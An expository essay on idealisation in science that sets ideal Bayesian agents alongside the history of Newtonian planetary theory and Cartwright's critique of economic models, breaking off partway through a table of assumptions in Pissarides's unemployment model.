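# Idealisation and the order of theory-building: ideal agents before bounded learners

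## What it means to solve the ideal case first

An idealisation is a description that its user knows to be false in some respect but reasons with anyway, because the truth is harder to handle. For example, a driver with 150 kilometres of motorway ahead may assume a constant speed of 100 kilometres an hour and conclude that the trip will take an hour and a half. The car's speed will actually vary, but the estimate is still useful, and the driver can correct it by adding ten minutes for the roadworks near the end.

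Many theorists recommend deliberately solving the simple, idealised problem first and then putting the complications back. Newton's astronomy is the usual example of this ideal-first order. Its merits are less clear when the object of study is an agent, something that forms beliefs and makes choices. Economists, philosophers and some AI researchers have worked out detailed theories of perfectly rational agents, but real agents, including people and trained computer programs, fall well short of perfection. The question is whether theories of perfect agents are a step towards understanding imperfect ones or a detour.

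### Idealisation and its kinds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes idealised models as deliberate simplifications or distortions that scientists use to make something complicated easier to handle or understand. Its examples include frictionless planes, point masses, and omniscient and fully rational agents.

Abstraction, unlike idealisation, leaves features out without asserting anything false about them. The driver's estimate omits the colour of the car, which does not make it less accurate, but it also assumes a constant speed, which is false. Some philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright and Uskali Mäki, also count neglecting a cause that matters as abstraction, even though this can make the description false. The narrower sense is worth keeping because it separates omissions, which are repaired by adding what was left out, from false assumptions, which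 have to be corrected.

De-idealisation means correcting or checking an idealised model by restoring some of what it left out or distorted. Philosophers usually trace the idea to a 1985 essay by Ernan McMullin. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) revisits one of his examples, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr assumed that the nucleus stays still, that the electron travels round it as a small particle without radiating, and that non-relativistic mechanics governs its motion. Physicists knew even then that these assumptions were not strictly accurate, but they could combine them with the values then available for a few physical constants to calculate the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits. The result came close to the measured value. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld restored one thing Bohr had left out, the effect of relativity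 on a fast electron. His version refined Bohr's energy levels, predicted a fine splitting of the spectral lines, and reduced to Bohr's model for an electron much slower than light, though it still treated the proton as having no parts.

Luo and Chua conclude that de-idealisation is piecemeal. Physicists check an idealised model against a less idealised one, because nobody has a complete description of the world. Luo and Chua also cite the philosopher John Earman's test, which holds that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when the idealisation is removed. Some idealisations fail, and their examples are Einstein's static universe and the mechanical aether.

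In Galilean idealisation, the kind McMullin described, the modeller simplifies to keep the problem tractable and intends to remove the simplification later. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) also describes a minimalist kind, in which the simplification stays because the model should contain only what matters to the phenomenon. His third kind, the use of several models side by side, bears less on questions of order. George Akerlof's 1970 model of the car market is minimalist. It explains the price gap between new and used cars by one factor, which is that one side of the bargain knows more than the other. Adding details such as showroom rents would not improve the explanation.

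A theorist who calls an idealisation Galilean is therefore committed to removing it later. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, report Robert Batterman's complaint that there is something paradoxical about this, because the justification for the falsehood depends on a removal that has not yet happened. They also doubt that modellers can simply reverse the idealisation.

An idealisation that nobody can remove may still be safe if it is the limit of a series. For example, if ice rinks behave more like a frictionless rink as their friction decreases, a physicist can study the frictionless case and apply the conclusions to real ice. Ronald Laymon proposed this condition in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it does not always hold. At a singular limit, as in the theory of phase transitions, the system at the limit can behave differently from the systems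 approaching it. Applying the condition to agents requires showing, case by case, that an agent behaves more like one with no limits as its memory and computing time increase.

### The ideal agent

An ideal agent is a modelled agent without limits on computation, memory or logical knowledge. Usually it is also Bayesian and maximises expected utility.

A Bayesian agent holds a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each possibility it considers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the two core rules. Credences in a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities sum to 1. When evidence arrives, the agent drops every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero and multiplies the others by a common factor, so that they sum to 1 again. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, that procedure gives Bayes' rule:

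P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the credence in H before the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true.

Suppose a walker has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain, and knows that the radio forecasts dry weather before 20% of wet days and 80% of dry ones. There are four possibilities: rain after a dry forecast (0.12), rain after a wet forecast (0.48), no rain after a dry forecast (0.32) and no rain after a wet forecast (0.08). The radio then forecasts dry weather, so the two possibilities with a wet forecast fall to zero. The remaining two sum to 0.44, and dividing each by 0.44 gives credences of about 0.27 in rain and 0.73 in no rain.

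Expected utility connects these credences to action. The expected utility of an act A is the average value of its possible outcomes o, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

An expected utility maximiser picks the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the sum with an umbrella and these utilities:

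| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

With a credence of 0.6 in rain, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the maximiser takes it. After the dry forecast, leaving it is worth about 7.3, so the maximiser leaves it.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the utilities change to 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry and unburdened, the ranking of outcomes stays the same. But at the original credence of 0.6, the totals become 4 for taking the umbrella and 4.4 for leaving it. An observer who knows only how an agent ranks outcomes cannot work out what it will do under uncertainty.

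The two Bayesian rules also don't specify a prior or a utility function. After seeing a hundred black ravens, one agent may grow more confident that the next raven will be black and another less confident, and both may have followed the rules, because they began with different priors. "The ideal agent" is therefore a family of agents with different priors and utility functions.

The theory's rules for credences assume logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The theory treats a proposition as the set of possibilities in which it is true. A mathematical theorem is true in all of them, so the agent's credence in it is 1. The agent is therefore certain, without calculating, whether a given 300-digit number is prime, though it may not know whether it will rain. *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, a philosophical defence of studying perfectly rational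 believers, lists logical omniscience among the norms that arguably no human can satisfy, along with infinitely precise credences and immediate revision of beliefs.

A bounded agent has limited time, memory and computing power. Examples include the walker who takes an umbrella whenever the sky is grey and a route-planning program that engineers wrote by hand. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data or reward rather than from rules a designer wrote. A neural network trained on the records of a million walks would be both bounded and learned. Its designers need not have built credences or utilities into it, and only investigation could establish whether anything inside it functions as either.

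The ideal agent thus differs from a learned system in two respects. First, it has no limits. This difference is a matter of degree, so researchers can give a network more computing power and see which way its behaviour changes. Second, the ideal agent is divided into beliefs and a fixed scale of value. If a network lacks that division, there is no obvious reason why more computing power should produce it, and the argument from smoother and smoother ice does not apply.

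### Three claims about order

Disputes over the ideal-first order often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The strongest is that the ideal case must come first, because nobody can solve the realistic problem without it. A more modest claim is that solving the ideal case first usually takes less work. The third, made by critics, is that starting with the ideal case misleads researchers by focusing their attention on features that real systems lack.

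One clear case of a realistic problem being solved while its ideal version was still unsolved would refute the claim that the ideal case must be solved first. The best support for the claim is conceptual. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* argues that judgements about perfect believers and ordinary ones use the same ranking of better and worse states of belief, and differ only in which options they treat as available. For example, a borrower ought to return her library books by six o'clock. Given that it is twenty to six and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both judgements apply the same library rules, but the second considers fewer options. On this view, a theory of bounded rationality includes the ideal ranking.

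Similarly, in political philosophy, *A Philosopher of Science Looks at Idealization* describes how everyday ideas of justice were confused, and how John Rawls derived explicit principles for designing institutions from an imagined agreement among equals. But these arguments are about which ideas depend on which, while the ideal-first order is about which to work on first. People could tell good reasoning from bad long before anyone wrote down the axioms of probability. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* itself concludes that ideal theory is an indispensable part of a shared research programme, which is compatible with working on the parts in any order.

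Testing whether it takes less work to solve the ideal case first requires a comparison with starting from the real case, but usually only one approach has been tried. The best evidence would come from rival groups that took opposite approaches to the same problem, or from a record of how much of the ideal solution people reused when they turned to the real one. Success after idealising is weak evidence on its own. Mäki (2020) says only that science seems to have made much of its progress thanks to idealisations or despite them.

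Every idealisation differs from the real case, so a critic needs more than that difference to show that the order misleads. Better evidence would be a result that people relied on and that then failed Earman's test, or years of work on puzzles that arise only under the ideal assumptions. The claim that the order misleads can be true in one field while the claim about cost is true in most others, and only the claim of necessity allows no exceptions.

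### Three uses of an ideal agent

People also use the same ideal agent for different purposes. It can be a standard for judging choices, by which the walker who left the umbrella at home with a 0.6 credence in rain made a mistake. It can be a description of behaviour, which an economist might use to forecast umbrella sales. It can also be a blueprint for an engineer trying to build a machine that computes expected utilities, or comes as close as the hardware allows.

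The case for the standard is about what credences agents should have, and people may well fall short of that standard. In one well-known argument, an agent has a credence of 0.75 in some proposition and 0.30 in its negation, which breaks the rule that the two sum to 1. If the agent will pay up to its credence for bets, it will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. It spends $105 and collects exactly $100, so it loses $5 whatever happens.

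The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory wrongly predicts people's decisions in many real-life situations, but that this does not settle how they should decide. It also distinguishes describing how people reach decisions from predicting what they choose, so a model may predict the choices correctly and get the mechanism wrong. The theory has problems as a standard for rational choice too. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences: infinite or unbounded values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

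An ideal can be sound as a standard and still fail as a blueprint. A machine with the umbrella utilities above might have time to consider only one state of the weather, the dry one. It applies the formula correctly to that part of the sum, gets 2 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it, and leaves it. The true expected utility of leaving it is 4, while a machine that always takes the umbrella without calculating gets 5. The first machine follows the ideal procedure more closely and does worse. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* similarly warns that, for belief, getting closer to the ideal may not always be an improvement.

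The word "ideal" makes these uses easy to confuse. A frictionless plane is ideal only in the sense that it is simple. A perfectly rational agent is also simple, but its defenders treat it as a standard for how agents should reason. Adding friction makes the model of the plane more accurate, and adding forgetfulness does the same for the agent as a description. When the agent is used as a standard, adding forgetfulness either makes the standard less demanding or, as the library example suggests, applies the same ranking to fewer options.

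Four questions then apply to any case of the ideal-first order: what the theorists idealised, whether they or anyone after them could restore what they had left out, whether the ideal result survived the restoration, and whether anyone in fact solved the ideal case first. For Bohr's atom the answers are fairly favourable to the policy. Sommerfeld restored relativity within three years, though physicists could not include the structure of the proton until decades later. The close agreement with the measured Rydberg constant survived after physicists gave up the picture of an electron on a definite orbit. The simpler model also came first, but this needs checking against the dates in each case, because textbooks tend to arrange a subject from simple to complex whatever order the discoveries came in.

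## Planetary motion from Newton to Mercury's orbit

The usual account of Isaac Newton's work on gravity is that he started with one planet orbiting a fixed sun and then added complications one at a time, though the real history is less tidy. People who favour starting with ideal agents have borrowed this story, in one case through a fictional dialogue about rockets. Newton's method worked partly because of some convenient features of the solar system.

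### Lakatos's sequence of models

In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1968) described Newton's work on planetary motion as a series of models. Newton began with a single point-like planet and a fixed, point-like Sun. In that model he connected Johannes Kepler's elliptical orbits with an inverse-square force, one that falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles. But the model contradicts Newton's own third law of motion, because if the Sun pulls the planet, the planet pulls the Sun equally hard, and the Sun cannot stay still. Newton therefore let both bodies revolve around their common centre of gravity. Lakatos adds that Newton made this change because of the conflict with the third law, not because of any observation.

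Newton next added more planets, each attracted by the Sun but not by the others. Then he replaced the points with solid balls, because a point with mass would have infinite density. According to Lakatos, the difficult mathematics of this step delayed publication of the *Principia* by more than a decade. Newton went on to spinning balls and their wobbles, and then to forces between the planets, which his law requires because it applies to every pair of bodies. He started to look "more anxiously at the facts" only at that stage, and he considered planets that bulge at the equator later still.

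Lakatos uses the word "model" for a set of assumptions that the theorist knows he will have to replace, and roughly how. On this view, Newton had no reason to worry when an early model disagreed with the observations. His early models were Galilean idealisations of the most defensible kind, because he planned from the start to remove the simplifications.

### The order of events

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that Lakatos wrote history as "rational reconstruction", which presents an episode as a series of reasonable responses to the problems the scientists faced. This can show the logic of Newton's models, but it cannot establish when he thought of each one.

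Astronomers could predict the planets' positions quite well before Newton had a theory. The philosopher of science George Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, lists seven methods of calculating orbits that Newton knew by about 1680, Kepler's and six rivals. All seven used an ellipse, and they differed mainly in how they located the planet on it at a given time. Kepler used the area rule, by which the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Several of the other methods used geometrical constructions instead. All seven were accurate to about five arcminutes, roughly a sixth of the Moon's apparent width, so astronomers could not tell from observation which method, if any, described the true motion.

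In December 1684 the astronomer Edmond Halley registered Newton's short tract on orbital motion with the Royal Society. Shortly afterwards Newton added a passage that historians call the Copernican scholium, in which he wrote that the Sun moves about the system's centre of gravity and that the planets therefore "neither move exactly in ellipses nor revolve twice in the same orbit". Each orbit depends on the combined motions of all the planets and on their actions on one another. Newton thought that calculating these motions exactly was probably beyond any human mind.

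The scholium supports Lakatos on an important point: Newton knew early on that his simple models were false and knew what they left out. But it counts against the order in which Lakatos says Newton developed them. Lakatos has Newton admit the forces between planets only after dealing with solid spheres, but the moving sun, the other planets and the forces between planets all appear in a single passage of the scholium, written soon after the first tract.

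The long delay is also doubtful. Robert Hooke wrote to Newton in 1679 to ask what orbit an inverse-square force would produce, Halley asked him again in 1684, and the *Principia* appeared in 1687. The problem of solid spheres could have delayed the book by more than a decade only if Newton's programme was under way well before Hooke's letter.

Smith also rejects the idea that Newton inferred the inverse-square law from Kepler's ellipse. An orbit can be very nearly an ellipse without the force being very nearly inverse-square, and Newton knew this. One of his actual arguments used the aphelion, the point of an orbit farthest from the Sun. For a nearly circular orbit under a force that varies as the distance to the power n, he showed that the angle from one aphelion to the next is:

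360° / √(3 + n)

If n is −2, the angle is exactly 360° and the aphelion stays where it is. If n is −2.01, the angle is about 361.8°, so the aphelion moves forward by 1.8° on every revolution and is on the opposite side of the Sun after a hundred revolutions. Astronomers had seen no such movement, so the exponent had to be very close to −2. Newton knew that the observations were slightly wrong, so he needed an argument like this one, which still works when the errors are small.

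The start of the sequence is better supported. Hooke and Halley had asked about a body moving under a single central force, and Newton answered that idealised question before he took on the rest. The solid spheres also belong in the sequence, whenever Newton introduced them. He had doubted whether the pull of a body as large as the Earth could follow an exact inverse-square law. He then proved that it would if the body were a perfect sphere whose density varied only with depth. Such a sphere attracts everything outside it as if all its mass were at the centre. This made treating planets as points an unusually easy idealisation to correct, because giving them their true size left their orbits unchanged.

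### The small parameter

The step from a fixed sun to a moving one is simple enough to work through in numbers. For two bodies of mass M and m that orbit each other at an average distance a, the period T follows from this formula, in which G is the gravitational constant:

T² = 4π²a³ / G(M + m)

Treating the Sun as fixed amounts to dropping the planet's mass m. If T₀ is the period calculated in that way, the corrected period for an orbit of the same size is:

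T = T₀ / √(1 + m/M) ≈ T₀ × (1 − m/2M)

Jupiter has about 1/1047 of the Sun's mass, so the correction shortens its period by one part in 2,094, or about 0.05%. That is roughly two days out of an orbit of about 4,333 days. The approximation on the right omits a term, 3/8 of the square of m/M, that would change the period by only about two minutes.

In practice astronomers time the period directly and work out the distance from it. The correction then makes Jupiter's orbit about 0.03% larger. Smith reports that this shifts the planet's calculated position by at most 12.4 arcseconds, where an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute. The best methods in 1680 had errors of about 300 arcseconds, so nobody could have seen the difference, and Lakatos was right that theory alone prompted the correction.

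The ratio m/M is a small parameter, and perturbation theory starts from a solvable case and adds corrections in powers of such a parameter. To find how Jupiter disturbs the Earth, an astronomer can calculate Jupiter's pull from the orbits the two planets would follow if neither affected the other. Those orbits are slightly wrong, but the error only slightly alters a correction that is itself about a thousandth of the main effect. She can calculate the influence of Saturn, which has about 1/3,500 of the Sun's mass, in the same way while ignoring Jupiter's. Effects that depend on both masses are proportional to the product of the two mass ratios, which is less than one part in three million. She can therefore usually calculate the two disturbances separately and add them.

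The exceptions arise when a weak force keeps pushing in the same direction. Jupiter and Saturn line up on the same side of the Sun about every 19 years, and between alignments Saturn completes a little more than two thirds of its orbit. Because neither orbit is exactly circular, the pushes before and after each alignment do not quite cancel. According to Smith, two of every three alignments fall on the side where the imbalance has the same sign, and this continues for about 450 years before the effect reverses.

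Leonhard Euler found in the 1740s that first-order corrections fell far short of explaining the observed motions. In 1785 Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated higher-order terms and found an oscillation of nearly 900 years that displaces Saturn by up to 60 arcminutes, twice the apparent width of the Moon. A small parameter therefore gives reason to hope that the neglected terms are small, but someone still has to check them.

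### Discrepancies as evidence

Smith argues that simple orbits are useful for more than rough prediction. He calls them "Newtonian idealizations", approximations that, according to the theory, would hold exactly in specifiable circumstances. Kepler's area rule, for example, would be exact if the Sun's pull were the only force acting on the planet. If a real planet departs from the rule in a regular way, and the observations and arithmetic are sound, the theory implies that some other force is acting. A departure from a curve merely fitted to the data does not support that inference, because it may only mean that the curve was the wrong choice.

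Astronomers could therefore work in a loop. They calculated an orbit, assuming that no further forces were at work, and compared it with the observations. If the difference had a clear pattern, they looked for a neglected physical source, such as an unknown body or an overlooked feature of a known orbit. The source had to have other effects that they could check, since otherwise they might have invented it to save the theory. Once they had confirmed it, they included it in the next calculation, which usually exposed a smaller discrepancy.

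Under these rules, a discrepancy refutes the theory only if the search for its source keeps failing over a long period. This matters because there was nearly always some unresolved discrepancy. Smith finds only one period in three centuries without a widely recognised discrepancy, about thirty years beginning in 1788.

The loop is a better defence of the ideal-first order than the general remark that simple problems are easier. Astronomers could isolate the effects of unknown forces only because they had calculated what the planets would do under known forces alone. But this defence requires a theory accurate enough for its errors to be informative, and in the 1740s it was not obvious that Newton's theory was that accurate.

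### The Moon's apogee

The Moon's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns. Its apogee, the point farthest from the Earth, goes once round the sky in about 8.85 years, according to Kol's history of the three-body problem, *The simplest complexity* (2025). That is about 3°3′ for each revolution of the Moon. Newton attributed the turning to the Sun's pull, but according to *Simple calculation of the Moon apsides motion* (2023), he calculated an advance of only 1°31′28″, about half the true figure.

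Newton wondered whether the Earth's magnetism might supply the rest. Smith points out that Newton still treated the magnetic force on the Moon as unknown. He could have set it at whatever value filled the gap, but then he would have had no independent evidence for it.

In November 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut told a Paris audience that the inverse-square law could not explain an irregularity in the Moon's motion. He proposed adding a term that falls with the fourth power of the distance, as *A Cassini pamphlet against Delambre on lunar libration and other issues* (2025) recounts. This term would matter near the Earth but be negligible at planetary distances. Euler also doubted the law, but objected that Clairaut's version did not fit Mercury's motion. Jean le Rond d'Alembert found the same shortfall but kept the law because it had explained other lunar irregularities, according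 to *The Reception of Newton's Principia* (2015).

On 17 May 1749 Clairaut announced that the original law was sufficient after all. He had carried the approximation further. For the Moon the small parameter is the length of its revolution divided by the length of the year, about 0.075, which is much larger than Jupiter's share of the Sun's mass. If we call this ratio k, the apogee's advance in one revolution, in modern notation, begins:

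360° × (3/4 k² + 225/32 k³ + 4071/128 k⁴ + …)

The fractions in front of the powers of k grow quickly, so the later terms are far from negligible:

| Terms included | Advance per revolution |
|---|---|
| k² | 1.51° |
| k² and k³ | 2.57° |
| k², k³ and k⁴ | 2.93° |
| Observed | about 3.04° |

The k² term alone comes to almost exactly Newton's figure. The k³ term removes about two thirds of the shortfall.

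Euler had suggested the question for a St Petersburg Academy prize: whether the Moon's irregularities were compatible with Newton's theory. *Clairaut, Euler and the figure of the Earth* (2022) records that Clairaut won the prize in 1751. By 1752 Euler was so convinced of the theory that he advised astronomers who found a disagreement with it to doubt their calculations first.

The episode fits Smith's loop only partly. The missing source was part of the Sun's pull that earlier calculations had left out, so the fault lay in the mathematics, but the size of the discrepancy could not have shown this. Clairaut first responded by changing the law. If he had stopped there, he would have altered a fundamental law to compensate for an incomplete calculation. Smith accepts that Clairaut, Euler and d'Alembert saw Newton's theory as a hypothesis to test by its predictions. His loop therefore describes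 astronomers' later practice better than it describes how they understood their work in 1747.

### Neptune and an irregular clock

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Over the following decades it strayed from its calculated path, and by the mid-1840s the error had reached 120 arcseconds. Jupiter and Saturn disturb Uranus by more than this, so astronomers could see the error clearly only because they had already subtracted those effects. One drastic suggestion was that the inverse-square law might weaken beyond Saturn. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams instead independently assumed an eighth planet and calculated where it should be, and observers who searched for it found Neptune.

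Neptune easily met the demand for effects besides the irregularities in Uranus's motion that it was proposed to explain. It was visible as a disc through a telescope, and it caused small disturbances in Saturn's motion that nobody had noticed. But the prediction was luckier than it looks. Smith notes that Adams and Le Verrier both gave the planet far too large a mass and a markedly elongated orbit, when its real orbit is almost circular. They got its direction in the sky right mainly because Neptune and Uranus had passed closest to each other in 1821, midway through the period the observations covered.

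In the twentieth century, some astronomers looked for a tenth planet to explain small errors that remained in the calculated motion of Uranus. In 1993 Myles Standish recalculated the orbit with a better value for Neptune's mass, based on spacecraft data, and the errors disappeared with no need for a tenth planet.

Smith's most impressive case is a less famous one, the motion of the Moon. In 1919 Ernest Brown completed a lunar theory with more than 1,400 terms that he and George William Hill had derived from gravity, but it still needed one extra term that Brown could not explain. Without that term, the Moon drifted up to 15 arcseconds ahead of and behind its predicted position in a cycle of roughly 225 years.

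The Moon's departures from its calculated motion meant that either some unknown force was acting on it or the Earth was turning unevenly. Astronomers used the Earth's rotation as their clock, so an uneven rotation would make every body in the sky seem to speed up and slow down together, with the fastest-moving showing the largest errors. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones found the same pattern in Mercury, Venus and the apparent motion of the Sun. Mercury's errors were about a third the size of the Moon's, as expected from its slower motion. Omitting any one of many earlier corrections would have hidden this match, so the calculation's failure to fit the Moon's motion led to strong evidence that those corrections represented real causes.

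### Mercury

Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly forward. In 1859 Le Verrier announced that it was advancing about 38 arcseconds a century more than theory could explain. Simon Newcomb revised the figure to 43 in 1882.

Seen from the Earth, Mercury's perihelion advances by about 5,600 arcseconds a century, but most of that comes from the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. Newcomb's 1895 figures put the rest at 575.1 arcseconds. The pulls of the other planets accounted for 531.7 of them, leaving only 43.4 unexplained, with an uncertainty of about 2.

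Astronomers looked for a source of the discrepancy, as they had with Uranus. Le Verrier's contemporaries searched inside Mercury's orbit for a small planet they named Vulcan. Newcomb reviewed several such proposals and rejected them all, often because the supposed matter would have disturbed other planets in ways nobody observed. A flattened Sun could also have caused the discrepancy, but measurements of the Sun's outline ruled out a large enough bulge.

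In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested slightly changing the exponent in the inverse-square law to explain Mercury's orbit. Newcomb put the required exponent at −2.0000001612. By Newton's formula, this would advance Mercury's aphelion by about 0.1045 arcseconds per revolution, which gives the missing 43 arcseconds over the roughly 415 revolutions Mercury completes in a century. But the Moon completes about 1,337 revolutions in a century, so the same change would move its apogee forward by about another 140 arcseconds. In 1903 Brown showed that the Moon's motion, which had once almost led Clairaut to abandon the inverse-square law, allowed the exponent to change by at most 0.00000004, about a quarter of the change required to explain Mercury's orbit.

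Albert Einstein accounted for the 43 arcseconds in November 1915 with general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory. The modern figures are 43.11 ± 0.45 arcseconds for the discrepancy and 42.98 for the relativistic effect.

Newton's theory had failed the test, but most of what astronomers had built with it survived. Einstein required his own theory to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak and unchanging, as it very nearly is in the solar system. Even for Mercury, the relativistic term in the equation of the orbit is about ten million times smaller than the main one. Einstein's theory accounts for the 43 arcseconds left after astronomers subtracted the 531.7 they had calculated from Newton's law. That agreement would be a strange coincidence if their calculation had been badly wrong. Smith argues that the lasting knowledge was the list of details that make a difference, such as Neptune's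 pull on Uranus, and that this list passed into the new theory intact. The exact ellipse, by contrast, never described any planet's orbit, as Newton had said in 1684 or soon after.

### What made the method work here

The history of planetary astronomy does not support the claim that the ideal case must come first. Seven methods predicted the planets' positions to within five arcminutes before anyone had derived an orbit from a force. Newton's simplest model also drew a good deal on this earlier work, from which he knew roughly what shape of orbit to explain.

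The Moon is better evidence that the ideal-first order saves effort, because astronomers tried both approaches on it. From Ptolemy onwards they had tried to describe its motion directly from observations, and none of the seven methods was adequate. Newton argued that they should derive the motion from the forces of the Sun and the Earth. In the 1750s Tobias Mayer used perturbation methods to produce a lunar theory good enough for navigation, but it took more than two centuries after the *Principia* for Hill and Brown's theory to match the accuracy of the planetary tables.

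Adding one more body is also not always a small step. Newton solved the two-body problem completely, but Kol reports that only two special families of closed-form solutions are known for three bodies of any mass. In Euler's, found in 1767, the bodies stay in a straight line, and in Lagrange's, found in 1772, they form an equilateral triangle. Otherwise, astronomers made progress where one body greatly outweighed the others, as the Sun does, or where two were close together and the third far away, as with the Earth, the Moon and the Sun. A system of three similar stars at similar distances has no small parameter, so the two-body solution is a poor guide to how they will move.

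In 1890 Henri Poincaré showed that even a simplified three-body system can be extremely sensitive to its starting point. Suppose an error in the starting positions grows tenfold every million years. Each tenfold improvement in measuring those positions then extends a reliable forecast by only one million years. Orbits in the solar system behave like this, but Smith notes that the errors take millions of years to build up, so they made no difference to the evidence he describes.

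Newton was fortunate in his subject because the Sun holds nearly all the solar system's mass, the orbits are nearly circular, the planets are far apart, and forces other than gravity barely affect them. For similar reasons, Nancy Cartwright regards planetary systems as a rare case of such an orderly arrangement occurring naturally. In most subjects, researchers have to build one in a laboratory, if they can build one at all.

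Newton applied the same theory and strategy to the shape of the Earth, but this work went much less smoothly. He calculated the shape and surface gravity that the Earth would have if it were a rotating fluid of uniform density, and he expected departures from those values to reveal how its density actually varied. But many different arrangements of density produce the same gravity at the surface, so researchers could not identify the actual arrangement from the departures alone. They proposed and compared hypotheses for two centuries without coming close to establishing any of them. They solved the problem only in the twentieth century, when they could use earthquake waves passing through the Earth.

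## Cartwright's objection and a model of unemployment

Astronomers could correct Newton's simple orbits one step at a time because they could calculate each correction from his law of gravity. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that economists are often in a worse position. She thinks many false assumptions are essential, but she objects when a result depends on details of the model that have nothing to do with the cause under study, because there is then no reason to expect the result outside the model. One of her main examples is a 1992 model of unemployment in which workers and employers maximise expected utility, so her objection also matters for theories of ideal agents.

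### Nomological machines

In her 1983 book *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, Cartwright argued that the fundamental laws of physics explain a great deal but do not truly describe how things behave. Newton's law of gravity, for example, gives the force between two masses. If the masses also carry electric charge, the total force between them is different, and they do not move as the law of gravity alone implies. The law accurately describes what bodies do only where nothing but gravity matters.

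Cartwright later argued that regular behaviour always requires a "nomological machine", a stable arrangement of parts with known capacities (*The limits of causal order, from economics to physics*, 2002). A capacity is what something tends to contribute, such as a mass's tendency to attract other masses. Pressing a toaster's lever, for example, reliably produces toast because of the way the manufacturer put together the spring, the heating wire and the timer, not because a law of nature connects levers with toast. Cartwright's own example is a pair of buckets ten feet apart. If someone drops six balls into one, there is no answer to how likely the other is to rise by six inches unless some mechanism connects them.

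Cartwright thinks social scientists often ask questions of this kind. Sri Lanka was a poor country with a high standard of welfare, and researchers wanted to know whether its spending on health, education and food vouchers was the cause. Some fitted a single equation to many developing countries, with one number for the effect of social spending on living standards. She calls this method crazy, because nobody had shown that the same social and economic machinery was at work in all those countries. She prefers the approach of the economist Amartya Sen, who looked for different causes in different places. He concluded that export growth reduced poverty in South Korea by raising the demand for labour, but only because the country also had rapid capital accumulation, suitably educated workers and a government that controlled the organised banks.

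### The idealisations Cartwright accepts

Galileo rolled balls down a plane he had made as smooth as possible, because friction would have hidden what gravity contributes to their motion. Cartwright (2007), in *The vanity of rigour in economics*, says criticising economic models for their unrealistic assumptions is like criticising Galileo for the smoothness of his plane. A ball rolling through gravel moves differently, but gravity pulls on it in the same way. Galileo's conclusion still applies there because it was about a tendency, not about how balls usually roll.

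Cartwright calls this Galilean idealisation. McMullin uses the same term for a simplification made as a temporary convenience, but in Cartwright's sense, removing friction is the purpose of the experiment, and putting it back would spoil the result.

An earlier version of her essay, in Fontaine and Leonard's *The Experiment in the History of Economics*, makes the comparison using two terms from experimental method. A result has internal validity if it holds in the experiment, and external validity if it also holds in the outside situations the experimenter cares about. The economist Robert Lucas recommended building "analogue economies", small invented economies about which the economist knows everything. Results about these economies have the best possible internal validity because economists deduce them, but external validity is harder to get. INET's *The Map Is Not the Territory*, an essay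 on the state of economics, compares such models to Tolkien's Middle Earth.

Cartwright thinks a model economy can still have external validity if economists use it to learn about a tendency, as Galileo did. But the result must come from the cause they have isolated, together with principles that also hold elsewhere. If Galileo could derive his result only for oak planes exactly two metres long, he would not know whether he had learned about gravity or about two-metre oak planes. Cartwright calls a model with this fault "overconstrained" and suspects that many economic models have it.

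### Pissarides's model of skill loss

Pissarides (1992), in *Loss of skill during unemployment and the persistence of employment shocks*, argued that a temporary shock to employment can have long-lasting effects because people lose skills while they are out of work. When unemployment lasts longer, employers expect less from the workers they might hire, so they create fewer jobs, which also hurts workers who have kept their skills.

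The central quantity is f<sub>t</sub>, the probability that a worker finds a job in period t. Pissarides set out to show that f<sub>t</sub> depends on the previous period's probability, f<sub>t−1</sub>, if unemployed workers lose skills, and that it does not if they keep them. Economists call this dependence persistence. Cartwright lists sixteen assumptions behind the first version of his model, which fall into three groups:

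| Part of the model | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Time and workers | Time passes in separate periods. There are two overlapping generations of fixed size L, and each spends exactly two periods in the job market. Every job lasts one period. In each period a worker is either employed or unemployed. |
| Meetings between workers and jobs | The number of jobs is worked out within the model. All workers and some jobs are available in every period. A job that finds nobody at the start of a period stays empty. Each worker or job meets at most one partner. The number of meetings rises with the number of workers and of jobs, at a diminishing rate, and doubles if both double. A worker's chance of meeting a job depends only on how many workers and jobs there are, and so does a job's chance of meeting a worker. |
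| Output and pay | A worker produces 2, but an older worker who was unemployed in the previous period produces only 2y, where y is less than 1 if skills decay. Unemployed workers have no output, income or utility. Opening a job costs 1/k, even if it stays empty. A Nash bargain sets wages. Workers and employers maximise expected utility. |

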